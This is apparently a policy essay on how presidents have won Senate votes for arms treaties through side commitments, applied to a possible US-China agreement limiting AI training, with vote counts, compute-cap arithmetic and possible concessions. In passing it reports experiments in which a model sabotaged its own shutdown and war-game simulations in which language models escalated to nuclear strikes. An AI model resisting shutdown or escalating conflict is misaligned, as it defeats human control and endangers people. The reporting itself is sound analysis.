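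On 25 September 1990 the Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0, with an updated list of safeguards attached. Better verification, rather than the safeguards, probably broke the deadlock, because the verification protocols were new, whereas the United States had had safeguards since 1963, throughout the years the treaties went unapproved. The end of the Cold War must also have helped, as none of the administration's witnesses expected Moscow to try to evade the treaties.

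It is less clear how much danger the new protocols removed. By 1990 American experts knew more about the geology of the Soviet test sites and had checked their seismic estimates against measurements made there. The committee could rule out any major Soviet violation since 1976. A few slight violations were possible, but experts could see no reason for Moscow to have committed them. The limit had apparently worked reasonably well without the protocols, but a cautious senator in 1976 could not have known that it would.

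Verification also carries risks. The committee warned that Soviet inspectors might spy on American weapons programmes, and found that nobody had finished assessing the risk at the Nevada test site. It recommended that, before completing ratification, the president certify that there were enough time and resources to prepare, including for counterintelligence.

Side commitments are a more reasonable substitute for verification when cheating would do limited damage. For example, a few hundred hidden Russian warheads would have changed little under the Moscow Treaty, which let the United States keep at least 1,700 deployed. A senator who thinks one undetected violation could be decisive should insist on inspections.

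### Money for monitoring

A president who makes a side commitment to fund monitoring is unlikely to lose any votes among the treaty's supporters, because the money pays for verification rather than weapons.

Spending on research can't replace access, though. No American research budget could have put an instrument 35 feet from a Soviet bomb. Other governments may also distrust evidence from American intelligence, so the Congressional Research Service suggested in 2009 that the United States share unclassified monitoring technology with the test ban's international organization, whose data might be more convincing abroad.

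Promises about monitoring can also fade. In 1990 Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, called the expensive intelligence systems needed for monitoring "the hidden cost of arms control" and feared that budget-cutters would sacrifice them. The condition of the Global Seismic Network, an open network of 152 stations that helps the United States detect nuclear tests, later gave his fear some support. By 2009, one of its main types of seismometer had been out of production for ten years, and the failure rate of another had tripled.

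### Restraint in one area, growth in another

Advocates of disarmament have long complained that side commitments defeat the treaties they are meant to save. The 1970s are their best evidence. Miller notes that between 1971 and 1980, the decade of the SALT agreements, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled. Many liberals concluded that arms control merely legitimized the arms race.

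Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, calls the price of SALT I "extremely high" in a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. That price included new submarines, bombers, cruise missiles and missiles with multiple warheads. By his account, negotiators needed almost two decades to limit and reduce these weapons, which the United States had bought as insurance.

Countries outside the bargain may react too. In his 1990 statement, attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report, Glenn argued that if the superpowers kept calling modernization necessary for their security, more countries would use the same argument to justify getting nuclear weapons. A president seeking 67 Senate votes can easily overlook these countries because they have no vote there.

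The damage a side commitment does depends on the treaty's purpose. The high rate of underground testing after 1963 largely defeated the hope that the Limited Test Ban Treaty would slow weapons development. But the treaty was also meant to end fallout from atmospheric tests, and moving the tests underground served that purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty likewise restrained missile defences even as the number of warheads rose. Without it, each side might have built more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

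### What hawks say they lost

Hawks complain that the treaties held back the United States more than its adversary. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, argues that the United States cut its arsenal under treaties but often failed to modernize what remained, while Moscow kept building better weapons and got around or violated the agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which published his paper, now calls the odds of an agreement that serves American security "slim to nonexistent".

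The hawks are right that promises lapse, as the decline in readiness for atmospheric testing showed. The claim that treaties made the country complacent is harder to support. The United States doubled its warheads during the SALT decade, which hardly looks like complacency, and the long pause in modernization came after the Cold War.

In *Restoring Nuclear Bipartisanship*, Maurer (2021), who wants more modernization, attributes its delays in the 1990s and 2000s to force reductions and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of these causes, treaties contributed only to the reductions. Krepon says modernization was delayed because the United States already had enough weapons.

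### The defence of the bargain

Krepon still defends the old practice of trading weapons money for treaties. In Arms Control Wonk's *The New Congress and the Lost Art of Political Compromise*, he says it "bothered everyone but was surprisingly successful", because nuclear dangers fell and eventually the arsenals did too. His shorter version, Defense One's *Nukes, the New Congress, and the Lost Art of Political Compromise* (2018), adds that the steep cuts came "when political conditions permitted". That qualification is large, because Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse did much to make those cuts possible, and it is hard to say how much credit the bargains in Washington deserve.

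Maurer defends linking modernization to arms control because both need steady support for decades and each is vulnerable to a new president or a crisis. He argues that the link gives each defenders in the other party. He points out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 29 years and START I lasted 18.

More recent events suggest that the link protects weapons better than it protects treaties. In 2018 Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, warned that his party's support for modernization depended on continued arms control. The United States left the INF Treaty the next year and New START expired in 2026, yet Congress authorized more money for the Sentinel missile than Donald Trump had requested. One reason, according to Krepon, is that funding weapons takes only a simple majority, while approving a treaty takes two thirds of the Senate. A president can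 also leave a treaty without a Senate vote.

### What would have happened without a treaty

Weapons work counts as a concession for a treaty only if it would not have happened otherwise. Nixon wanted most of what he conceded in 1972, and Obama added at most $16 billion to win votes.

The true figure for New START could be larger, because the treaty may also have won Democratic votes for the rest of the money. In Brookings' *Two halves of the same walnut*, Frank Rose notes that George W. Bush had failed to build support for modernization. Opposition from both Republican and Democratic Congresses stopped his two main programmes, a weapon for destroying buried targets and a replacement warhead. Rose doubts that the later consensus on modernization would have formed without New START or something like it.

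American weapons programs have continued after arms treaties failed or ended. SALT II never took effect, but American defence spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, according to *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020), and Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 bomber that Carter had cancelled. Stockpile stewardship continued after the Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and modernization has continued since New START ended.

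A programme can outlive a treaty that helped start it, so this evidence doesn't settle the question. Late in Obama's second term, officials considered scaling back the plans he had begun in 2010 but left the decision to the next administration. By then the programmes had their own momentum, and the ratification bargain may have contributed to it. Still, the missiles, submarines and bombers were ageing, and most of the replacement work would probably have gone ahead without a treaty, perhaps later and after more argument.

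### Why Moscow did not object

Moscow apparently said nothing about the increases Carter and Obama offered. Kreps and colleagues think this silence fits a common understanding that arms control spurs work in other areas and is as useful for military planning as for reductions. A Russian planner who knows that the United States can deploy only 1,550 warheads knows roughly what to prepare for, even if the missiles carrying them are new.

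Moscow was also modernizing. Krepon writes that the Kremlin pursued similar "safeguards" after SALT I, and Miller describes the Soviet effort in the 1970s as even more energetic than the American one. If Moscow had complained about American programmes, it would have drawn attention to its own. Under New START, new American missiles also counted against the same limits as the ones they replaced.

Moscow did object to other American weapons. Woolf recounts that Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 when the United States began deploying intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Russia withdrew from START II in 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Neither American step was a side commitment, but a president can learn from both. Moscow tolerated the replacement of old weapons within agreed limits, but reacted much more strongly to missiles that could strike it with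 little warning and to defences that might weaken its retaliation.

The hypothetical treaty gives a rough idea of how much of the American cut a president could give back before the adversary would be better off without the treaty. If the adversary cares about the contest as much as the pivotal senator does, that point comes when total American effort has risen from 0.05 to about 0.17, not far below the original 0.2. The president could therefore give back more than three quarters of the cut. A real adversary might respond much sooner, and without a diplomatic protest, by cheating or by building something the treaty doesn't cover.

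### Packages A, B and C

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 study of the test ban describes three points on a scale of possible packages:

| Package | What it contains | How the treaty's supporters see it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measures most senators could accept, such as continuing stewardship and training scientists | Little reason to object |
| B | Measures many supporters dislike | Worth accepting to win the remaining votes |
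| C | Measures so stringent that they cost more than the treaty is worth | Better to have no treaty |

The study defines package B as whatever it takes to win the 67th senator. If the other 66 votes are secure, the treaty's fate depends on whether those supporters can accept that senator's demands. Supporters will normally feel some discomfort, because a package they liked would probably not persuade anyone who doubted the treaty. But an opponent may demand package C to make the supporters give up on the treaty themselves.

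To find where B becomes C, supporters have to separate the new weapons work from work that was coming anyway, and compare how long the treaty and the weapons will last. Suppose they value a treaty at 10 points a year and expect it to last 15 years, or 150 points in total. The promised weapons do 8 points of harm a year for 40 years, or 320. If three quarters of those weapons were coming anyway, the deal adds 80 points of harm and the treaty is worth having. If half were coming anyway, the deal adds 160, which is more than the treaty's 150, and supporters should reject the deal.

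Nobody can measure these things so precisely, but the exercise shows which estimates matter most. If modernization was inevitable, New START's drawbacks seem small. If the treaty helped create the consensus for modernization, as Rose believes, its drawbacks seem larger to someone who dislikes the weapons, though a senator who wants them would count them as a benefit.

Some demands belong in package C regardless of the calculation. One is a concession that restores the activity the treaty is meant to stop, such as test explosions under a test ban. Another is a weapon that would make it unsafe for the other side to carry out its cuts, because that side could then abandon the restraint the United States wanted from the treaty. A demand is also excessive if it loses more votes among supporters than it gains among sceptics.

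Supporters should decide how much they will concede before the bargaining starts, rather than leave that to the president. Once he has submitted a treaty, he may concede more than it is worth to avoid a defeat. Senators who support the treaty have less to lose from his embarrassment and can refuse terms that he would accept. Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire did something close to this when they wrote to Carter in March 1979 to oppose an arms build-up.

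## Whose votes an AI restraint deal would need, and what they fear

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a detailed draft agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence too early. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states the draft's premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Many senators would reject that premise, but the draft shows what they might have to vote on.

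### What the draft would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training, the process in which a model learns from data. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Training run | Rule |
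|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Banned |

The ceiling is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Anyone could keep running existing models.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move its AI chips into declared facilities, except for groups no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week for 10²² operations, so anyone cheating with one small unmonitored group would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴.

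Better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in nine days what once took two years. The draft therefore also bans research into more powerful general training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips, but permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover.

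Under the MIRI draft, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, on the same "supreme interests" grounds as in nuclear treaties. START I, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls perhaps the closest precedent, required six months' notice and let a departing country keep its missiles. The MIRI draft would require a departing country to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. If it then seemed to be building superintelligence, the others could sabotage or bomb its facilities. A senator could fairly say that the United States could leave the treaty only by first giving up its AI industry.

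In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues (2026) still say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### A narrower proposal

On 23 September 2026, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators asked Donald Trump to seek an AI agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) describes their letter, which asks for much less than the MIRI draft:

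| | MIRI draft | Senators' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Fixed limits on training | Common testing rules, and a request to consider a mutual pause |
| Research | Bans some of it | No ban proposed |
| Military AI | Covers military computers, with special inspection rules | Talks on keeping humans in control of weapons |
| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Talks on technical ways to check compliance |

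A senator who signed the letter has not endorsed anything like the draft. Testing rules would let companies keep building more capable models, and asking a president to consider a pause does not commit anyone to pausing.

### What hawks fear

The National Institute for Public Policy, which doubts that any new nuclear treaty would serve American security, published a hawkish case against AI limits in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours such limits because "Beijing intends to cheat". They say that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China.

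Dodge and Hochberg also think inspectors would have nothing to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a hacking campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory. This is a good argument against a treaty that tried to limit how people use AI, but a weaker one against the MIRI draft, which mostly relies on counting chips and training runs. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible point of control, and they want the United States to restrict China's access to it, including chips already in circulation. If governments can't find smuggled chips, that policy will be evaded too.

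But their evidence of smuggling does count against the draft, because an agreement would work only if each side believed the other had declared nearly all its hardware. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

The draft also has a weakness that Dodge and Hochberg don't discuss. Inspectors could visit a suspicious undeclared site only if the agreement's executive council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so China could block a visit to a Chinese site. MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections. The newer draft relies more on each country's own intelligence agencies, which hawks may prefer, but opponents could easily attack the inspection veto in a Senate debate.

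A second fear is that the United States would give up its lead. Dodge and Hochberg say China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". If both sides complied, the better American models would remain in use, and China could not train models that surpass them. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and would lose the lead itself if China cheated successfully or stole the models.

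The third fear concerns war and espionage. Dodge and Hochberg write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. They point to an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws by April 2026, and to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an earlier Anthropic product to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The draft's training limits have explicit exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medicine, but none for weapons or cyber operations. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored at all. Senators on the Armed Services Committee would probably press this objection hardest, because it holds even if China complies.

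Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger from AI itself. They cite experiments in which a model sabotaged its own shutdown, and they call control over the spread of the most advanced systems "incredibly important". They want the United States to achieve that control alone, through export controls. But by the estimates they cite, the American advantage in chips and chipmaking tools will last only five to ten years.

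### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections. *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) puts their caucus at 56 in the new Senate, which leaves 44 Republicans. Alaska's race was the last to be called, and the state certified the result on 23 November, according to *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026).

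To reach 67 votes, a treaty would need this many Republicans:

| Democratic caucus votes in favour | Republicans needed | Share of the 44 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 11 | 25% |
| 50 | 17 | 39% |
| 44 | 23 | 52% |

About 32 percent of Republican senators backed New START. If the same share backed an AI treaty, it would get 14 Republican votes and could pass even if three Democrats voted against it. If only 7 percent backed it, as with the test ban in 1999, it would get three Republican votes and fall eight votes short even if every Democrat voted for it.

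Democrats might not all vote for it. In September, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with them, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Chuck Schumer, the party's leader, has concentrated on denying China advanced American chips and the equipment to make them. That position is compatible with a treaty, but it could also lead a senator to conclude, as Dodge and Hochberg do, that America should restrain China without restraining itself.

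Schumer will be majority leader and will have a large say over whether a treaty reaches the floor. Van Hollen challenged him for the post and won 12 votes, as Lee (2026) reports in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. Senators choose leaders for many reasons, so those votes are weak evidence of whether they support limits on AI.

Republicans have less reason to support a deal while their own president resists regulation. After meeting Xi in September, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on rules for advanced AI (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). He named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. In November he softened his tone, saying he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But later that month he told foreign leaders that his government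 opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Trump would nevertheless find it easier to win consent than a Democratic president would. If he brought all 44 Republicans with him, he would need only 23 votes from the Democratic caucus, and 17 Democrats have already asked him to negotiate. His signature would also be more convincing, as Nixon's was, because he is known to dislike regulation. So far he has shown no sign of wanting a treaty that limits development.

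A Democratic president could not submit an AI restraint deal to the Senate before January 2029, and by then voters will have elected another third of the chamber. The count of 11 Republicans is therefore a guide only to the next two years, and a deal might come up later.

### Who could vouch for a deal

A Democratic president would need an endorser whom Republicans trusted on China. The natural candidates are the senior Republicans on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, who see secret assessments of Chinese AI that most of their colleagues don't. Chuck Grassley of Iowa could help with one part of the case. The MIRI draft relies on whistleblowers to expose cheating, and he has sponsored a bill to protect whistleblowers in the AI industry. The draft also takes its definition of AI from that bill. But the bill doesn't give him the standing on defence that Nunn had in 1979.

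Schumer could reassure Democrats who worry about China, because he has pressed for chip controls. He would be less persuasive to Republicans, who would expect a Democratic leader to support a Democratic president. A senator who shared all of Dodge and Hochberg's views would not endorse a deal, since they think no agreement could restrain China.

The Joint Chiefs would still testify on how limits would affect American forces. The intelligence agencies would matter more than in most nuclear debates, because the draft depends on them to find hidden chips and to judge independently whether China is complying. Doubts from their leaders could defeat a deal as easily as doubts from a general.

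Most of the people who know how to build the most advanced AI work for private companies, so nobody in government has quite the position that the weapons laboratories had in 1963 or 1999. Scher and colleagues count 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or papers for six leading models, and they estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to lead the development of such a model with a very large budget.

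These companies have a stronger interest in the outcome than the weapons laboratories did. A test ban threatened the laboratories' preferred method, but stewardship money gave them other work. The MIRI draft would forbid the AI companies' next products, which investors have already funded. But a freeze would also let the leading companies keep selling their current products while preventing rivals from training anything better. A senator would therefore have reason to doubt any company's claims about whether limits are dangerous or safe.

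Testimony against a company's own interest should carry more weight. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, although such warnings also make the product look powerful. Barrett reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act in the same week that Sanders introduced his bill. None of these statements is a direct answer about whether the speaker could accept a particular treaty, which is what Carl Levin got from the laboratory directors in 1999.

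The government could develop its own experts. According to the senators' letter, it already tests some advanced models before release, but only if companies volunteer them. Scher and colleagues recommend that a permanent federal team assess models and that companies brief officials privately. Academic scientists could also testify. Some have less money at stake, but they may not know what the companies' newest systems can do.

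### Routes around the two-thirds vote

MIRI called the first version of its proposal a treaty and the later one an agreement. It describes the change as mostly rhetorical, but under American law the change could affect how many votes a president needs.

The easiest route is a political commitment that is not legally binding. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither step needed a Senate vote. Scher and colleagues suggest that such steps could lead to a full agreement. The two leaders might first declare certain uses of AI off limits, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on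 power grids and hospitals. Later they could exchange yearly reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs.

A president might also sign a binding executive agreement on his own authority. The 1961 law that requires a treaty or legislation for cuts in armaments would be an obstacle if the deal covered military computers. The law might not apply to a deal limited to commercial AI training, but opponents would surely argue that advanced AI is an armament.

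A president could not carry out the MIRI draft alone. Congress would have to set new criminal or civil penalties for banned research and fund the compensation that the Constitution requires if the government takes chips from their owners. The more realistic way to avoid the two-thirds vote is a congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves as an ordinary law. Democrats will control both houses from January. If the Senate keeps its rule that ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes, four Republicans would be enough, instead of the 11 needed for a treaty.

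Such a law could also pass sooner, which matters because Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as models improve and chips spread. But it would be less durable than a treaty. Although presidents have also left treaties without a Senate vote, winning 67 votes at least shows that much of the other party accepts the deal, which makes that party's next president less likely to leave it.

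The early collapse of an AI deal could do more damage than the early collapse of a missile treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power would keep growing during the pause even if both sides complied, so a country that broke the pause late could reach and pass the level where development had stopped faster than one that broke it early. The plan would also have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If a new president cancelled it after the 2036 election, the race would restart with far more computing power on both sides than when the pause began.

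## Concessions that could be offered for an AI restraint deal

A president who wants the Senate's consent to an AI restraint deal will have to offer hawks something the deal does not restrict. This is harder than it was with missile treaties, because so much AI work can also help build more capable AI. Published plans for slowing AI focus on limits and verification, so most of the possible concessions are inferred from the history of nuclear treaties. The main exceptions, which published proposals already include, are jobs for displaced researchers, better monitoring and chip controls.

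How much a president can offer depends on the deal. The MIRI draft would halt development and permit little beyond running existing models and building narrow applications. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder approach in which each AI company would log what its chips do and regularly publish the share of its computing that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. Two governments could write a similar limit into a treaty.

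### Military and cyber-defence uses of existing models

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted a ban on atmospheric tests in return for a vigorous programme of underground testing. A president could similarly promise to equip the armed forces and the defenders of government networks with the best AI models that already exist. This would address the fear that the United States would face AI-driven attacks without good AI of its own.

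The hardware is affordable. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100 chip, so 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff.

The main danger is secrecy, because the armed forces would want to run these models in buildings that foreign inspectors can't enter, and inspectors outside can't easily tell whether the chips are running a model or training a new one. Running the models also produces data. Dean and Larsen keep a separate category for customer use that companies feed back into training, and military use could help train new models in the same way.

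The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can improve a system's output by giving it more computing power while it runs. A large military programme might therefore keep getting better results from a model even after its training has been frozen.

Some of the treaty's supporters would dislike this concession for another reason. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five showed some escalation, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, but a later study of 12 newer ones found similar behaviour.

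### A public laboratory for displaced researchers

The test ban safeguards promised to keep the weapons laboratories modern and their scientists employed. AI hawks could similarly worry that the best researchers would leave the field or the country, and that the United States would be unable to catch up if the deal collapsed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes funded placements in safer research for former AI developers, partly because this would make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them. A single public laboratory would go further than these placements.

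According to the Congressional Research Service, the three weapons laboratories received $3.3 billion for their weapons work in fiscal 2008. The same sum would provide $660,000 for each of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, which would have to cover their computing as well as their salaries. Many of them could probably earn more elsewhere.

The laboratory's staff would have plenty to do without building better models. They could study current models, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. They could also work on monitoring methods and defences against hacking.

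But the people who know how to make AI safer often also know how to make it more capable. If the laboratory let them keep improving training methods, those improvements would gradually undo any limit on computing.

### How better algorithms erode a computing cap

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They modelled a model's ability, C, as

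C = k log F + b

F is the number of operations in training, k shows how much ability extra computing adds, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Llama models. Within each family the developers had used the same algorithms and data, so differences in ability came from computing. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

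The MIRI draft treaty caps the largest training run at 10²⁴ operations. If training became six times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the cap would achieve what once took 36 times as many operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is about nine times what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. To keep models from becoming more capable, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²². The largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could perform that many operations in under three weeks.

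The sixfold figure is very uncertain, and small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal after two years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | What a fixed cap permits after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Low end for Ho and colleagues | No change |
| 2× | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4 times the effective computing |
| 3× | Estimate cited by Scher and colleagues | 9 times |
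| 6× | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 36 times |
| 50× | High end for Ho and colleagues | 2,500 times |

Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale of training, because they lacked the data to test this. If gains are slower for small training runs, a low cap would last longer than estimated in the table.

Their results give a rough idea of what a cap alone would achieve. The ability of the leading models has risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. If training compute were held constant, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year, so a cap that left research untouched would slow progress by a little under half.

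A promise to maintain AI laboratories is risky because it would pay the people who improve algorithms to stay together. Even if progress by them and everyone else slowed so that algorithmic efficiency took twice as long as usual to double, effective computing under the cap would still grow sixfold in two years.

The laboratory's charter would have to forbid research on general training methods, and someone would have to decide what that covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for companies. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the limit, which is a sensible rule for the laboratory too. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which seems less safe under a low cap, where one good idea can matter more than many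 chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

The parties could instead limit what models can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who prefers this to measuring computing alone because gains in efficiency seem to drive much of the acceleration. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the measure ignores the later stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific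 problems. A laboratory could keep improving its models at that stage without reaching the limit.

### Readiness to resume

Safeguard C promised that the United States could quickly restart atmospheric tests. Under an AI version, the United States would hold chips, staff and plans in reserve in case China broke the deal. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, and they would become obsolete even if unused.

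If China secretly starts forbidden training, the United States falls behind until it notices the violation and resumes its own work. If the two countries start level and advance at the same speed whenever they are working, the gap is about the time the violation goes unseen plus the time the United States needs to resume. If those take four and eight months, the United States falls a year behind. A reserve that lets it resume in two months reduces the gap to six months. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if only the United States paused, so a six-month loss might leave the two countries roughly level.

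China would presumably want a reserve too, and a reserve also helps a country that plans to cheat. Suppose each side needs eight months to prepare without a reserve and two months with one, and the United States notices Chinese preparations after four months:

| Event | No reserves | Reserves on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to prepare | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| The United States notices and begins to prepare | Month 4 | Month 4 |
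| China starts forbidden training | Month 8 | Month 2 |
| The United States resumes | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| How far the United States falls behind | 4 months | 4 months |
| Warning before forbidden training starts | 4 months | None |

The formula still holds if d counts from the start of training, in which case d is minus 4 without reserves and plus 2 with them. Here the reserves don't reduce the gap, and they remove the four months in which other governments could have protested, imposed sanctions or sabotaged the project. A reserve is therefore most useful against a country that can hide its preparations, and makes everyone less safe if inspectors would have noticed those preparations.

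Measuring the gap in months may also understate the danger. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. If so, a country that gets four months ahead may use its better models to extend the lead.

The MIRI draft leaves almost no room for this promise, because a country that withdraws has to help disable its large clusters over 12 months. Under a pacing treaty, a special reserve is hardly necessary, because companies could move chips from serving customers back to research. Extra idle chips would also make cheating easier. Dean and Larsen count spare chips, downtime and new equipment as idle, and in one of their examples these make up 7 percent of a company's computing. If a company already at the 20 percent limit on capabilities research secretly used this idle capacity for it too, it would reach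 27 percent.

### Money for monitoring and intelligence

Hawks who think China will cheat would probably want more money for detecting it. Safeguard D was a similar promise in 1963, and the Defence Department spent about $101 million on monitoring in fiscal 1964 (roughly $1 billion at today's prices). For AI, the money would pay for tracing chip sales, watching electricity use, rewarding informants and training analysts. The MIRI team also wants members to share intelligence and to allow inspections within 24 hours when someone raises a credible concern.

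A fixed sum pledged for monitoring would buy less security every year. As algorithms and hardware improve, governments have to monitor more of the world's computing, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate the paper cites, the smallest group of chips that would cause concern shrinks to a ninth of its size in two years. A monitoring pledge should therefore either increase funding each year or specify a result, such as the size of hidden cluster that the agencies must be able to find.

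Dean and Larsen consider their basic method for auditing companies from the inside too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent.

This concession is the least likely to damage the deal, but it still could. An intelligence officer looking for hidden training runs may come across trade secrets, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. If China caught an American agency passing Chinese methods to American companies, it would have good reason to close its sites to inspectors.

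### Yearly certification with a way out

Some senators would fear that the United States would stay in the deal long after it had stopped working. Clinton's safeguard F addressed the same fear about the test ban, and included a yearly judgement on the warheads. These judgements went ahead even without the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 2009 the secretaries of energy and defence had given the president 13 assessments that the stockpile was safe and reliable without testing.

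For an AI deal, the heads of the intelligence agencies could certify each year that they had found no serious violation and would probably detect one within, say, three months. Issuing the certificate would cost almost nothing, but the agencies could not do so honestly without funding for monitoring.

Outside evaluators could supply part of the evidence of compliance. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving them ongoing access like that of employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He wants governments to require the same of other leading companies. Such a requirement would help the United States prove its compliance to Beijing. American officials would need equally good access in China to judge Chinese compliance, and they are much less likely to get it.

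An automatic withdrawal trigger would be dangerous. A president who disliked the deal could appoint an intelligence chief who would refuse to sign the certificate, and opponents in Congress could cut the monitoring budget until no chief could honestly sign it. Beijing would also have to prepare every year for an American exit, perhaps by keeping a larger reserve. It would be safer to require the president to explain a missing certificate to the Senate and say whether he intended to withdraw.

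### Chip export controls

Hawks who worry about losing the American lead would probably ask for chip controls first. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei's essay set out a plan for slowing AI and also asked Washington not to sell China the chips or the tools.

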